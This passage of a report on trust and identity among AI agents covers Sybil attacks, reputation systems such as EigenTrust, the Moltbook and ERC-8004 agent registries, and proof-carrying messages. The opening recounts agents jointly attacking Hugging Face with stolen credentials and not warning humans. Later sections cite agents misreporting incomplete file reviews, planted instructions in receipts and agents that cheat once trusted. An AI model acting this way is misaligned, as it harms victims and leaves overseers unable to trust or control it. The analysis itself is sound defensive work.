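### The agents that held back

About 500 of the agents on the board did not take part in the attack, but few of them are known to have refused. Many were no longer running when the attack began, and a few kept working on their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues describe one clear refusal, by an agent that saw what another was doing to Hugging Face, judged it malicious and decided to stay away.

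Others objected only to particular steps. One agent had credentials that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It left the machines alone because of the ethical risk but kept using its stolen access. Another agent had found a way to send email and asked the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. The agent that had found the first Hugging Face credentials vetoed this as social engineering, or manipulating a person into granting access, and the agent that had asked complied. But the right of veto depended on goodwill. One agent announced a riskier plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none arrived.

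Most of the group took part, so the others could not have outvoted the attackers, but any one of them could have tried to warn a human. The search for such attempts found only three to six agents that considered warning a human, and none tried. Some reasoned that reporting was not part of their task. Others thought they had no way to reach anyone, but did not look for one. A few instead raised their concerns on the message board where the other agents were organising the attack.

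## Many valid identities run by one operator

On 13 July, 19 of the OpenAI agents posted public keys on their message board. Someone who saw only the board could not have known that the keys belonged to 19 different agents, because a single agent could have generated them all in a moment and every signature would still have passed the check. Security researchers use the term Sybil identities for identities that look independent but that one party controls. Sybil identities undermine every limit on how many faulty agents a group can withstand, because those limits are based on the number of participants and the group sees only keys.

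Suppose ten honest agents use a procedure that needs n ≥ 3f + 1, the limit for groups whose messages are unsigned or may arrive late. An attacker joins under several names, and each name adds one to both n and f. With four fake identities, the group has 14 members and needs 13, so the guarantee holds. A fifth brings the group to 15 members when it needs 16. In general, h honest agents can withstand s fake ones only if h + s ≥ 3s + 1, which means

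s ≤ (h − 1)/2.

With a fifth fake identity, the attacker can get a quorum for two conflicting decisions. A quorum of the 15 members is ten votes, so the five fakes can sign "pay" with five of the honest agents and "reject" with the other five. Two compromised agents could do the same in a group of four.

If all messages are signed and arrive on time, the ten honest agents can withstand nine fakes, but a tenth breaks the guarantee. The number of fakes they can withstand grows only in proportion to the number of honest agents. Under the stricter rule, ten honest agents can withstand four fakes and a hundred can withstand 49, but an attacker who can create identities freely can easily exceed either limit.

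### Why a stranger cannot prove that it is only one party

John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) asks whether the members of a network can detect by themselves that one party is running several identities. Its model favors the defenders. Every message reaches everybody within a known time, and any two participants can use public-key cryptography to set up a private, authenticated link. An identity can be the hash of a public key, which nobody else can forge, but two such keys may still belong to the same party.

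Without a trusted authority, a participant can only test newcomers itself or rely on what others say about them. A useful test has to demand something that one party could not do for two identities at once. Douceur considers three such tests, which require a newcomer to reply within a short time, store a large amount of unique data, or solve a computational puzzle. In the puzzle, the tester picks a random number y, and the newcomer has to find x and z such that the hash of x, y and z joined together ends in a given number of zero bits. The newcomer can find x and z only by trial and error, but the tester can check them with a single hash.

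Such a test limits an attacker only to the number of identities its resources can support. If the weakest honest participant is a laptop that can just solve one puzzle in the time allowed, an attacker with twenty times its computing power can solve twenty and present twenty identities. Making the puzzle harder to stop the attacker would also shut out the laptop. In the group of ten honest agents, an attacker with five times the resources of the weakest member is already too strong.

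The tests must also run at the same time. If the tester examines newcomers one after another, an attacker can use the same machine to solve each puzzle in turn and pass the test for any number of identities. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking for excerpts of the data and drop any identity that no longer has them. But a storage test works only if the data fills most of a participant's disk, which leaves little room for anything else.

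Letting members vouch for newcomers makes matters worse. If a group accepts anyone vouched for by three accepted identities, three dishonest members can introduce as many fakes as they like. Two can do the same if together they have the resources of five ordinary participants, because they can pass the tests under at least three names and use those to vouch for the rest.

Even an attacker with a single laptop can exploit vouching if the honest members do not coordinate their tests. Suppose twelve honest members test newcomers in groups of three, each group at a different hour. The attacker can present a different identity to each group and end up with four identities, with three honest members vouching for each. If every dishonest party can do this, a procedure that can withstand faults in a third of its identities can withstand dishonesty in only a twelfth of the parties.

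Douceur concludes that self-policing requires nearly equal resources, simultaneous tests across the whole system, and more vouchers than there are faulty participants. He considers these conditions unrealistic in a large network. Nearly equal resources look even less plausible for today's AI agents, which run on anything from a laptop to a data centre.

### What a certifier has to guarantee

The general remedy is a trusted authority that gives each party exactly one identity. Ordinary certification only ties a key to a name, so a company can properly hold certificates for a hundred names, and all of them will verify.

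*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely, but notes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that nobody gets two certificates. In practice, someone has to check applicants by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive. The certifying authority must also find and revoke lost and stolen identities, and all participants have to trust it. *SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, considers such trust difficult or impossible to establish worldwide, particularly if users have to hand over sensitive information.

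Some systems depend on an authority without appearing to. For example, a system that allows one identity per internet address relies on the organisations that allocate addresses. Douceur warns that a change in how they allocate them can remove the protection even if the system itself hasn't changed. Yu and colleagues point out that attackers can also steal addresses.

### Fees, deposits, puzzles and proof of a human

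Where no authority exists, a group can try to make identities expensive. A registration fee works only if it exceeds what an attacker can gain from one more identity. At $10 each, the five fake identities cost $50, far less than the attacker gains if they get a $10,000 payment approved. A fee high enough to deter this attacker might also keep out honest participants who run small businesses.

A deposit costs honest participants less, since they get it back. But the group can confiscate it only if someone can show that its owner cheated. Two conflicting signed messages would show this, but a single false statement about an expense would not.

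Computational puzzles have the weaknesses that Douceur describes, and a group that repeats them to keep out fake identities makes its honest members do useless work indefinitely.

Limiting each newcomer's influence also fails if there are enough newcomers. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, gives every new identity a small minimum weight. If that weight is a hundredth of an established member's, a thousand new identities have as much influence as ten established members. The paper notes that an attacker can start thousands of agents at almost no cost, so it calls for registration costs per operator, limits on how fast anyone can create identities, and monitoring for suspicious patterns.

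Proof of personhood is meant to ensure that a distinct human stands behind each account. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, proposes at most one root credential per human. It compares this to existing checks based on state documents, telephone numbers or credit cards, which are hard to scale. The scheme depends on the issuer recognising people who apply twice, and on people not selling or lending their credentials. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, are a much weaker version. An attacker can copy them to another website and have its visitors solve them, and capable agents increasingly solve them unaided.

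### Limits drawn from who trusts whom

SybilGuard and its successor SybilLimit avoid fees and a central authority by using a social network. Each identity is a point in the network, and each link represents a trust relationship between two people. An attacker can create any number of fake identities and link them to each other, but linking them to honest people requires winning those people's trust. Yu and colleagues call the links between the honest and fake parts of the network attack edges. When many fake identities connect to the honest part through only a few attack edges, those edges form a bottleneck, which both protocols exploit.

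SybilGuard works as follows:

1. Each participant fixes at random, for every link by which a route might arrive, the link by which it will leave. Two routes that cross the same link in the same direction therefore merge and stay together.
2. Each identity follows a route of a fixed length through the network and registers its public key with the participants along it.
3. A verifier accepts an identity only if their routes cross and the participant at the crossing confirms the key.

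Two honest routes nearly always cross if they are long enough. A route from a fake identity has to go through an attack edge to reach an honest verifier's route. Routes that pass through the same attack edge merge, so they can differ only in how many steps they have left. Each route can carry only one key, so fewer fakes get through an attack edge than there are steps in a route.

With N honest participants, SybilGuard's bound on the number of fakes per attack edge grows in proportion to √N log N, and SybilLimit's only in proportion to log N. In a simulated network of a million honest participants, this came to about 2,000 for SybilGuard and about 10 for SybilLimit. SybilGuard no longer limits the number of fakes once there are more than roughly 15,000 attack edges, while SybilLimit works up to about 100,000.

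To outnumber the million honest participants, an attacker would need about 500 attack edges under SybilGuard and nearly 100,000 under SybilLimit. Breaking a procedure that needs n ≥ 3f + 1 takes half as many fake identities, so about 250 attack edges would be enough under SybilGuard and about 50,000 under SybilLimit.

Both protocols assume that the honest part of the network is "fast mixing", meaning that a short random walk can end up practically anywhere in it. Yu and colleagues found that 10 to 20 steps were enough in three real networks with up to nearly a million members. The protocols also assume that honest people rarely link to fakes, which is harder to satisfy. On the Chinese social network Renren, many fake accounts had few links to each other and many to genuine users, so no bottleneck separated the two groups. An attacker can also take over an honest member along with all of that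 member's links. SybilLimit counts such a member as a fake from then on.

Links between agents would probably be even less reliable unless they reflected relationships between the agents' owners. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that only 1.09% of links formed by comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, were mutual, compared with 20% to 30% in typical human networks. Most agents responded to whatever new post they came across, so a comment was not a sign of trust.

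*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies a bottleneck to payments, limiting how much money honest agents can lose instead of how many fakes can join. Each link between agents has a capacity, which is the amount one agent is willing to risk on the other. A payment goes through only if the links between payer and recipient have enough free capacity, and it reserves that capacity until the payer reports how the transaction went. A good or neutral report releases the capacity, while a bad one uses it up permanently.

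Suppose two honest agents each extend $10 of trust to a dishonest one. The dishonest agent can create thousands more identities and give the links among them capacities of $1,000, but honest agents never have more than $20 at risk. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk stayed within the limit. The design assumes that the agents with whom all trust starts are honest. It also relies on the payer to notice fraud, because a payer that reports success after a fraudulent transaction makes the capacity available again.

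### Moltbook and other places full of agents

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and soon reported 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz then found that anyone could read and change the site's database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, those agents belonged to only about 17,000 people, an average of 88 agents each. A simple program could have registered millions more, and the site had no way to tell whether an "agent" was an AI or a person using a script.

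The database also exposed every agent's access token, so an outsider could post as any agent. Moltbook fixed this within hours of Wiz's report. After that, tokens again identified which account had posted, but one owner could still have any number of accounts.

The average of 88 comes from a very uneven distribution. In the *MoltGraph* (2026) data, the site's founder owned 2,328 agents, many of them created for maintenance and testing, and no other owner had more than four. Most registered agents were probably never active. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) counted 175,036 that posted or commented in the site's first two months. Idle accounts do no harm in a discussion, but they would matter in a vote where every registered agent counts.

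Li found that four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4% of the total, nearly all of them on 5 February. When several of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person controlled all four. The timing is strong evidence of coordination, but the comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which could mean several operators or one who used many different prompts. Detection by timing works only after the accounts have been active, and an operator who knows about it can add random delays.

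Registries on public blockchains have a similar problem. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 173,473 agents registered on three blockchains under ERC-8004, a standard that lets anyone register an agent without permission. On Ethereum, the top 1% of wallets (accounts that hold blockchain assets) owned 58.5% of the agents, and 446 batch transactions created almost half of them. Across the three blockchains, only 3% to 15% of agents had a valid registration file that listed a service they offered.

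Large holdings can have innocent explanations. One account, linked to a platform called Nookplot, received 6,975 agent identities and passed on all but 66 of them to different addresses. Conversely, one operator could control many agents even when ownership is spread across many wallets. On BNB Smart Chain, the top 1% of wallets owned only 12.1% of the agents, but about 85% of the agents with a usable description used one of two template texts. The registry doesn't show whether many customers of one service used its standard text or one operator used many wallets.

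### What should count as one agent

Among humans, the natural unit of identity is one person. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) argues that proofs of personhood don't transfer to AI agents, which have no body to examine and which anyone can copy at almost no cost. It suggests basing uniqueness on a model's fingerprint, a statement from the operator or a deposit, but doesn't choose among them. One person may also have good reasons to run thousands of copies, such as testing software or answering customers.

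The table applies four possible units to the agents on OpenAI's message board in July.

| Unit | OpenAI's board | How a cheat gets extra votes | Who might lose a fair vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running copy | about 1,200 | starts more copies | nobody |
| Model | 2 | alters a model slightly and renames it | separate companies that use the same model |
| Operator | 1 | opens accounts under other names | customers of a platform that runs agents for them |
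| Legal person | 1 | sets up more companies | independent departments of one company |

What a group should count depends on the danger it faces. To stop one party from outvoting the rest, it has to count whoever controls the agents, usually the operator or the legal person behind it. To guard against shared mistakes, it should count models and sources of information. A service worried about overload should count running copies, because each one uses computing power regardless of who owns it.

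Within one company, a rule of one vote per owner would be useless. Agents A, B and C in the expense example all belong to the same company, so they would share one vote. The company created them and knows how many there are, but it has to worry about whether one planted instruction or one stolen password could give an outsider control of all three.

### Tying agents to accountable owners

Several recent proposals would let an owner run many agents but make the common owner recognisable. Reid and colleagues propose binding every agent to a human so that other agents can see when several belong to the same person. A group could then give all of that person's agents a single shared vote. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) requires each agent's identity to belong to a legal entity that has passed an identity check. The entity proves this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that a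 statement is true without revealing the details behind it. To prevent duplicates, such a system has to give an entity the same label each time it registers an agent, even if the system hides the entity's name.

No widely trusted organisation yet issues such identities to agents. Reid and colleagues compare this to website encryption before Let's Encrypt, a free and automated certificate service that became almost universal. But checking that an applicant has no second identity is much harder to automate than checking that it controls a web address, which is all Let's Encrypt has to do.

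Participation is also voluntary, and people who run agents on their own machines have no obvious issuer. A group that accepts agents without credentials may admit fakes, but rejecting them would exclude many honest agents. Credentials are also hard to revoke without a central service that everyone consults. The usual solution is to make them expire quickly, which suits short jobs better than agents that run for months.

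When Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, Meta executive Vishal Shah described the site as "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners", The Decoder reported. In January, Moltbook's database already linked agents to owners by email address and X account, but the site didn't limit how many agents an owner could have. Linking agents to owners didn't ensure good behaviour either. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes people who got around the site's agent verification to run large spam campaigns and plant instructions for other agents.

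An owner may also refuse to take responsibility for an agent's actions. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists this as a threat that identity systems must handle, alongside swarms of individually valid identities. A verified name helps a victim only if the law holds the owner responsible and a court can reach them.

Even perfectly enforcing one identity per owner would not make the owners honest. If five of fifteen owners are dishonest and work together, they break the same guarantee as one owner with five fake identities, because f is the number of faulty participants, whether or not they are related. The attacker would have to recruit four accomplices instead of generating four more keys, which is harder but possible with money.

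An attacker may not need accomplices. Reid and colleagues include attacks in which an agent compromises other agents and acts through them. If an attacker uses one poisoned document to take over agents belonging to five honest owners, it controls five properly certified identities. The registry correctly lists five different owners, none of whom knows about the attack.

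## Reputation scores for agents

If every agent belongs to an accountable owner, B can find out who sent a report, but not how often that sender's earlier reports were true. Reputation systems add a record of past behavior. After each transaction, someone rates the agent, and software combines the ratings into a score that others can look up. These scores depend on authentication, because ratings of A mean little if anyone can act in A's name.

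A shared record helps receivers pick reliable agents, and it gives agents that want more business a reason to behave. Loiseau's lecture course *Network Economics* (2016) illustrates the incentive with a repeated game. Two partners each earn 1 if they cooperate. If one cheats while the other cooperates, the cheater earns 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. The discount factor δ is the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. If the same two players meet every round and each stops cooperating for good once cheated, neither gains by cheating when δ is at least 0.5.

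In a group of 100 players with random partners, a cheater meets the same victim again once in 99 rounds on average. If only the victim retaliates, Loiseau's condition for cooperation is δ ≥ 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of other players, which is about 0.995 here. If everybody can see who has cheated and refuses to cooperate with cheaters, a δ of 0.5 is enough again.

### How EigenTrust computes a score

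Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed a scoring method for file-sharing networks, where dishonest members ("peers") offered fake files. Each peer i keeps a balance s_ij for every other peer j, the number of good downloads from j minus the number of bad ones. Software turns these balances into shares:

c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_k max(s_ik, 0)

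The shares each peer gives out add up to 1, so a dishonest peer can't boost an accomplice by reporting a million good downloads. A negative balance counts as zero, so a peer that has cheated another peer a hundred times gets the same share from it as a stranger does.

To judge a peer it has never dealt with, i asks the peers it trusts and gives more weight to those it trusts more. It can then ask the peers that they trust, and so on. In a well-connected network, everyone who continues this long enough arrives at the same scores t, which satisfy

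t_j = Σ_i c_ij t_i.

A peer therefore scores well if peers with high scores rate it well. Its score is also the fraction of time a visitor would spend there if they moved between peers at random, choosing each next peer in proportion to the current peer's shares.

### A ring of colluders

Suppose a network has two honest agents, P and Q, and one attacker who runs X and Y. P has dealt only with Q and gives Q all its trust. Q has had eight good transactions with P and two with X, so it gives P 0.8 of its trust and X 0.2. X and Y rate only each other. All four agents start with a score of 0.25, and the software applies the formula repeatedly.

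| Round | P | Q | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Each round, a fifth of Q's trust flows into the ring and none flows back. By completing two good transactions, the attacker eventually gains nearly all the trust in the network.

EigenTrust counters this with pre-trusted peers, such as the network's founders. The update becomes

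t_j ← (1 − a) Σ_i c_ij t_i + a p_j,

where p_j divides a total of 1 equally among the pre-trusted peers and is zero for everyone else. The visitor now jumps back to a pre-trusted peer with probability a at every step and so can't get stuck in the ring.

If P is the only pre-trusted peer and a is 0.2, the scores settle where

t_P = 0.64 t_Q + 0.2
t_Q = 0.8 t_P
t_X = 0.16 t_Q + 0.8 t_Y
t_Y = 0.8 t_X.

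The solution is about 0.41 for P, 0.33 for Q, 0.15 for X and 0.12 for Y. The ring's share of the trust has fallen from nearly all of it to 26%. Adding more fake members can't raise that share, because trust enters the ring only through Q's ratings.

Mutual praise still raises the ring's scores, though. If X gave its trust to P instead of Y, X would score only 0.07 and Y would score nothing. Increasing a to 0.5 would cut the ring's share to about 6%, but P alone would then hold 62.5% of all trust. The method also fails if a pre-trusted peer joins the ring, so Kamvar and colleagues suggest choosing very few, such as only the network's designers.

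### What simulated attackers achieved

Kamvar and colleagues simulated networks with about 60 honest peers, three of them pre-trusted. Peers chose download sources at random, with probability proportional to each source's score, because always choosing the highest-scoring source sent most requests to a single peer. Kamvar and colleagues reserved 10% of requests for peers with a score of zero, so that newcomers could build up a record.

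When 40% of peers formed a ring and offered only fake files, 87% of downloads were fake without reputation scores and about 10% with them. Some of the remaining fakes came from honest peers, who passed on a bad file by mistake 5% of the time.

Attackers did more damage if they sometimes behaved well. With 20 attackers and 53 honest peers, the share of fake downloads peaked at 28%, when the attackers sent genuine files half the time. Attackers needed fewer genuine files if they divided the work, with some sending only genuine files and using the trust they earned to vouch for partners who sent only fakes. To cause 5,000 fake downloads, such a team had to supply about 400 genuine files, while attackers who each mixed genuine and fake files had to supply more than 1,000. EigenTrust assumes that peers who provide good files also tend to rate others honestly, and these attackers deliberately break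 that assumption.

The simulations also assumed that the network computes the scores correctly. In the proposed design, several peers compute each score, and a majority vote settles disagreements. Kamvar and colleagues therefore warn that a ring with more than 40% of the peers could corrupt the scores themselves.

The method is harder to apply to reports than to files. Someone who downloads a song soon notices if it is a fake. But when B pays an expense because A reported that the manager approved it, the payment goes through even if the report is false, so B has no reason to complain. The false report counts as a success unless the accountant later finds that the manager never approved the expense. A's score therefore reflects how rarely A has been caught in an error, which is the same as reliability only if somebody checks the reports.

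Raters may also have reasons not to report a bad experience. Suppose half of all suppliers are good and satisfy 85% of customers, while the other half are poor and satisfy 45%. A dissatisfied customer should conclude that the supplier is probably poor, but that the next customer still has a 54% chance of being satisfied. If the system rewards raters for agreeing with each other, this customer does best by claiming to be satisfied.

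A method called peer prediction removes this incentive. Software uses each rating to estimate how likely another customer is to give a good or bad rating, and rewards the rater according to how well this forecast fits the other customer's actual rating. Each rater then does best by being honest if the others are honest. But the raters can also settle into always reporting satisfaction. Loiseau considers this less likely, though copies of one language model might easily all do it.

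### Why a copied network defeats equal treatment

Pre-trusted peers have a special status, which many open communities would like to avoid. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that a rule can't resist Sybil identities if its scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the members are. The only exceptions are trivial rules, such as giving everybody the same score. A rule resists Sybil identities if nobody can use them to catch up with a member who ranked higher.

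The proof works by copying the whole network. Suppose some rule ranks P above X. X creates fake identities P′, Q′, X′ and Y′ and has them rate each other exactly as the originals do. Swapping every original with its copy would leave the pattern of ratings unchanged. A rule that ignores who the members are must therefore give P′, which X controls, the same score as P.

The attack works against any such rule and needs only public ratings and enough new keys. According to Loiseau, the theorem holds even if an attacker can add only one identity.

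The argument fails with pre-trusted peers, because only P is on the list of founders. It also fails if B measures trust from its own position in the network. One way to do this is to limit the capacity of each link, as AgentValve does, and calculate how much trust could flow from B to the agent in question. If B trusts Q with 5 and Q trusts X with 2, X can receive only 2. Copying the network doesn't help X, because all the new links lie beyond the link from Q to X.

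An attacker can lower another agent's score this way, though it can't raise its own. Suppose B trusts X with 2 and C with 1, and X and C each pass their amount on to W, so W's score is 3 and X's is 2. X can split into two unlinked identities, one that receives B's trust and another that vouches for W. W's score then drops to 1, and X ranks higher. PathRank, which ranks agents by their shortest route from B, also prevents this. An agent can lengthen the shortest route to W only if it is on that route, in which case it is closer to B and already ranks above W.

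With personal scores, B gets no score for an agent that no chain of trust reaches, and a marketplace can't display one number that is right for every customer. Traupman's *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* calls full personalisation a necessary condition for resisting Sybil identities. The theorem requires only some unequal treatment, so a community could measure everyone's trust from the same founder if all members accepted that founder. But unequal treatment doesn't guarantee protection. EigenTrust treats its pre-trusted peers differently, yet the attacker in the example more than doubled X's score by having Y praise it.

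### The price that newcomers pay

A cheat with a bad record may not need a ring if it can return under a new name. In Loiseau's game, a player could cheat for a gain of 1, discard the name and start the next round with a clean record. An entry fee of at least 1/δ (about 1.05 if δ is 0.95) stops this. The fee has to be slightly higher than the gain because the cheat pays it one round later.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studied an alternative in which established members treat newcomers badly until they have "paid their dues". In Loiseau's game, a newcomer who cooperates while an established partner cheats gets −1 instead of 1. Because of this loss of 2, nobody gains by cheating once and starting again as a newcomer.

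Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement supports significantly more cooperation than treating newcomers poorly, in a large group whose members have limited lifetimes, can change their names and occasionally make mistakes. Honest newcomers are treated poorly too, because nobody can tell them from cheats who have come back under new names. This may be an especially big problem for AI agents, since a company may launch new ones every day. The company could reduce the problem by letting new agents use its reputation, but then one bad agent would damage the reputation of all the others.

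EigenTrust reserves 10% of requests for newcomers, which makes entry easier, but Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can exploit this. An attacker with thousands of new names could capture nearly all of these requests, send a fake file each time and discard the name. Honest newcomers would then rarely get a chance to prove themselves.

### Ratings on the ERC-8004 registries

The largest public attempt to give AI agents a reputation is *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), the standard for registering agents on blockchains. Its first draft appeared in August 2025, and its registries opened on Ethereum in January 2026. By October they held more than 550,000 agent identities, according to Zhang and colleagues. An identity registry gives each agent a number, and a reputation registry stores ratings under that number. The standard also provides for a validation registry,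 where independent parties would record checks of an agent's work, but Xiong and colleagues found none in operation by May 2026.

An early version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specification let clients rate an agent only if the agent had signed a permission for them. It acknowledged that Sybil attacks were still possible, since an agent could give permission to its owner's fake clients. The version now in use has dropped this requirement. Anyone may rate an agent except its owner and authorised operators, and owners can get around that exception by opening another wallet.

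The registry doesn't set a standard scale either. Users have entered ratings out of 5, ratings out of 100, response times and revenue in dollars as plain numbers. A client that requests a summary gets the average of whichever entries it selects. To move an average from m to τ when an agent has n ratings, an attacker needs one more rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero, and the registry accepts numbers far larger in magnitude.

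Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would help only a little. An agent with four ratings that average 85 needs two more ratings of 100 to reach 90. Xiong and colleagues calculate that the median agent on each of the three blockchains they examined could pass 90 with one more top rating. The table shows the cost of such a rating and the results of their search for coordinated reviewers.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
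|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no usable rating if flagged reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets had received their first funds, directly or through other wallets, from the same source. A shared source doesn't prove a shared owner, because a cryptocurrency exchange may send first funds to many unrelated customers. In many cases, though, the reviewers' behaviour also suggests a shared owner. Members of the largest groups went from agent to agent leaving the same scores and labels, and one reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

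The flagged ratings raised some agents' scores and lowered others'. Among agents that also had other ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain. The study doesn't establish whether anyone lost money because of a manipulated score.

Very few ratings came with any evidence that the reviewer had used the agent. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings included neither a proof of payment nor a reference to a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never made the kind of payment that customers of these agents usually make.

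Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed scales, medians instead of averages, a limit on each reviewer's influence, and ratings tied to real transactions. Medians stop a single absurd rating from deciding the score, but rated agents on Ethereum have only two ratings on average, so three fake ones would usually control the median. Requiring proof of payment also gives limited protection, because an attacker can pay its own agent and keep the money. Their most important proposal therefore seems to be grouping reviewers by source of funds or certified identity and limiting each group's influence.

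AgentValve, the payment system that limits how much honest agents can lose, also addresses dishonest complaints. An attacker posing as a customer could otherwise use them to destroy honest agents' trust in each other at almost no cost. In Zhang and colleagues' design, an attacker can gain a trusted route to honest agents only by paying honest providers and rating them well, and a route can have at most H_max links. Each dollar paid in this way can then destroy at most H_max − 1 dollars of trust between honest agents. With a limit of four links, $1,000 in payments could still destroy up to $3,000 of trust.

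### One betrayal after a good record

Even perfectly accurate ratings leave room for an agent that behaves well until cheating becomes profitable enough. Suppose each honest transaction earns the agent 1 and it discounts the future by a factor of 0.95 per transaction. After the current transaction, its future honest business is worth

0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … = 0.95 / (1 − 0.95) = 19.

If cheating would end future business worth 19 times what an agent earns from one honest transaction, the agent profits by cheating whenever it gains more than that amount on top of its honest earnings from the current transaction. For a supplier's agent that makes $10 per job, that amount is $190. A customer who relies only on the supplier's reputation should therefore not pay it $500 in advance, however good its record is.

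The deterrent is weaker if the agent might escape detection. If customers discover only 30% of betrayals, the expected loss falls from $190 to $57, so cheating pays whenever it gains the agent more than $57. The deterrent is even weaker for an agent with only five transactions left, because its future business is worth just $43.

A limit on each customer's risk may not be enough. If twenty customers each pay $150 in advance, none of them exceeds the $190 limit, but the agent can take a total of $3,000 before the first complaint appears. Customers would have to limit the total at stake, as AgentValve does, and this requires a shared record of open transactions. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) likewise proposes a protocol that limits the damage each malicious or incompetent user can do.

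A patient attacker can do harm without losing its good reputation. Kamvar and colleagues describe a peer that sends a virus in response to every hundredth request and a genuine file the rest of the time. They state that EigenTrust doesn't deal with this attack. The peer has a 99% success rate, and the score doesn't reflect how much more damage a virus does than an ordinary bad file.

### When the agent does not bear the loss

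All these calculations assume that whoever decides to cheat also loses the future business, which isn't true when an agent is compromised. If an employee plants an instruction in a receipt and A reports a false approval, the employee gets the $100 and A's record suffers. The value of A's future business doesn't deter the employee. A good record may even attract attackers, because receivers are less likely to check what a highly rated agent tells them. Reputation can still give A's operator a reason to protect A better, because the operator loses business after an attack.

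A misaligned agent makes its own decision, but it may not care about its score. If training has taught A to close claims quickly, the prospect of a worse rating next month gives it no reason to leave today's claim open. An agent with long-term goals may care about its score and behave perfectly until it has access to something valuable enough to risk that score for.

A clean record doesn't help distinguish an honest agent from one that behaves honestly until it gets a good opportunity to cheat. Suppose 1% of agents are of the second kind. After 1,000 honest transactions, the probability that a given agent is one of them is still 1%, because both kinds would have produced the same record. The record does help identify careless agents and impatient cheats, which are probably much more common.

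### Old records and new models

An operator can replace the language model behind an agent and keep the agent's name, key and ratings. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, an AI developer objected that an agent's registered identity doesn't include its model, even though agents can behave very differently depending on the model they use. ERC-8004 also lets an owner sell an agent's identity. The ratings stay with the agent's number, so a buyer can acquire a good record without having earned it.

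An average can hide such a change for a long time. Suppose an agent has 1,000 good ratings and no bad ones when its operator installs a new model that fails half the time. The share of good ratings stays at 90% or above for the next 250 transactions, even though about 125 of them fail. Giving recent ratings more weight would reveal the problem sooner but would also discard useful evidence about agents that haven't changed.

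A registry could instead start a new record whenever an agent's model or instructions change. This would make the ratings more informative, but an established agent would have to rebuild its reputation after every update. Operators might then delay security fixes to keep their scores. As a compromise, the registry could let the new version keep part of the old record if it first passes tests on cases similar to those the old version handled.

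A record can become uninformative when the work changes, even if the model stays the same. If A has reported 1,000 approvals and the accountant has found all of them correct, B can be 95% confident that A's error rate is below about 0.3%. But this applies only to claims like the ones A has already handled. If none of those 1,000 receipts contained a planted instruction, B can't tell from A's record what A will do when it reads one.

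## Messages that carry evidence for their claims

If B could check A's claim directly, it would not have to predict how A reacts to a planted instruction. When A reports that the manager approved the $100 expense, B could require a record of the manager's answer, stored somewhere A can't write to. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) develops this idea into a protocol called Proof-Carrying Messages. Each claim comes with log records that support it, and the receiver's software checks those records instead of judging whether the sender is trustworthy.

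An agent's own report is weak evidence even when nobody has attacked the agent. For *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, to review every file in a collection. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent skipped at least one file entirely. In 80.4% of those runs, its report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues identified the skipped files from the recorded tool calls, which someone reading only the report would not have seen.

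### One refund request, step by step

In Ghosh's example, agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81. A claims that an employee, Alice, approved the refund and that the refund software passed its tests. The evidence comes from two programs that A can't control. One, the signer, keeps the log and holds all the keys. The other, the executor, runs commands for A and reports the results directly to the signer.

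1. A asks the signer for permission to request refunds of up to $200 on order 81 for one hour. Company policy requires a human decision, so the signer logs the request and waits for Alice.
2. Alice approves exactly these terms under a personal login. The signer logs the answer and issues a signed permission.
3. A has the executor run the tests. They pass, and the signer logs the result as coming from the executor.
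4. A writes its message to B and attaches the permission and the relevant log records. The signer confirms that the message comes from A, adds the time and a one-time number, and signs everything together.
5. B's software checks the signature, the permission and the records, and marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed.

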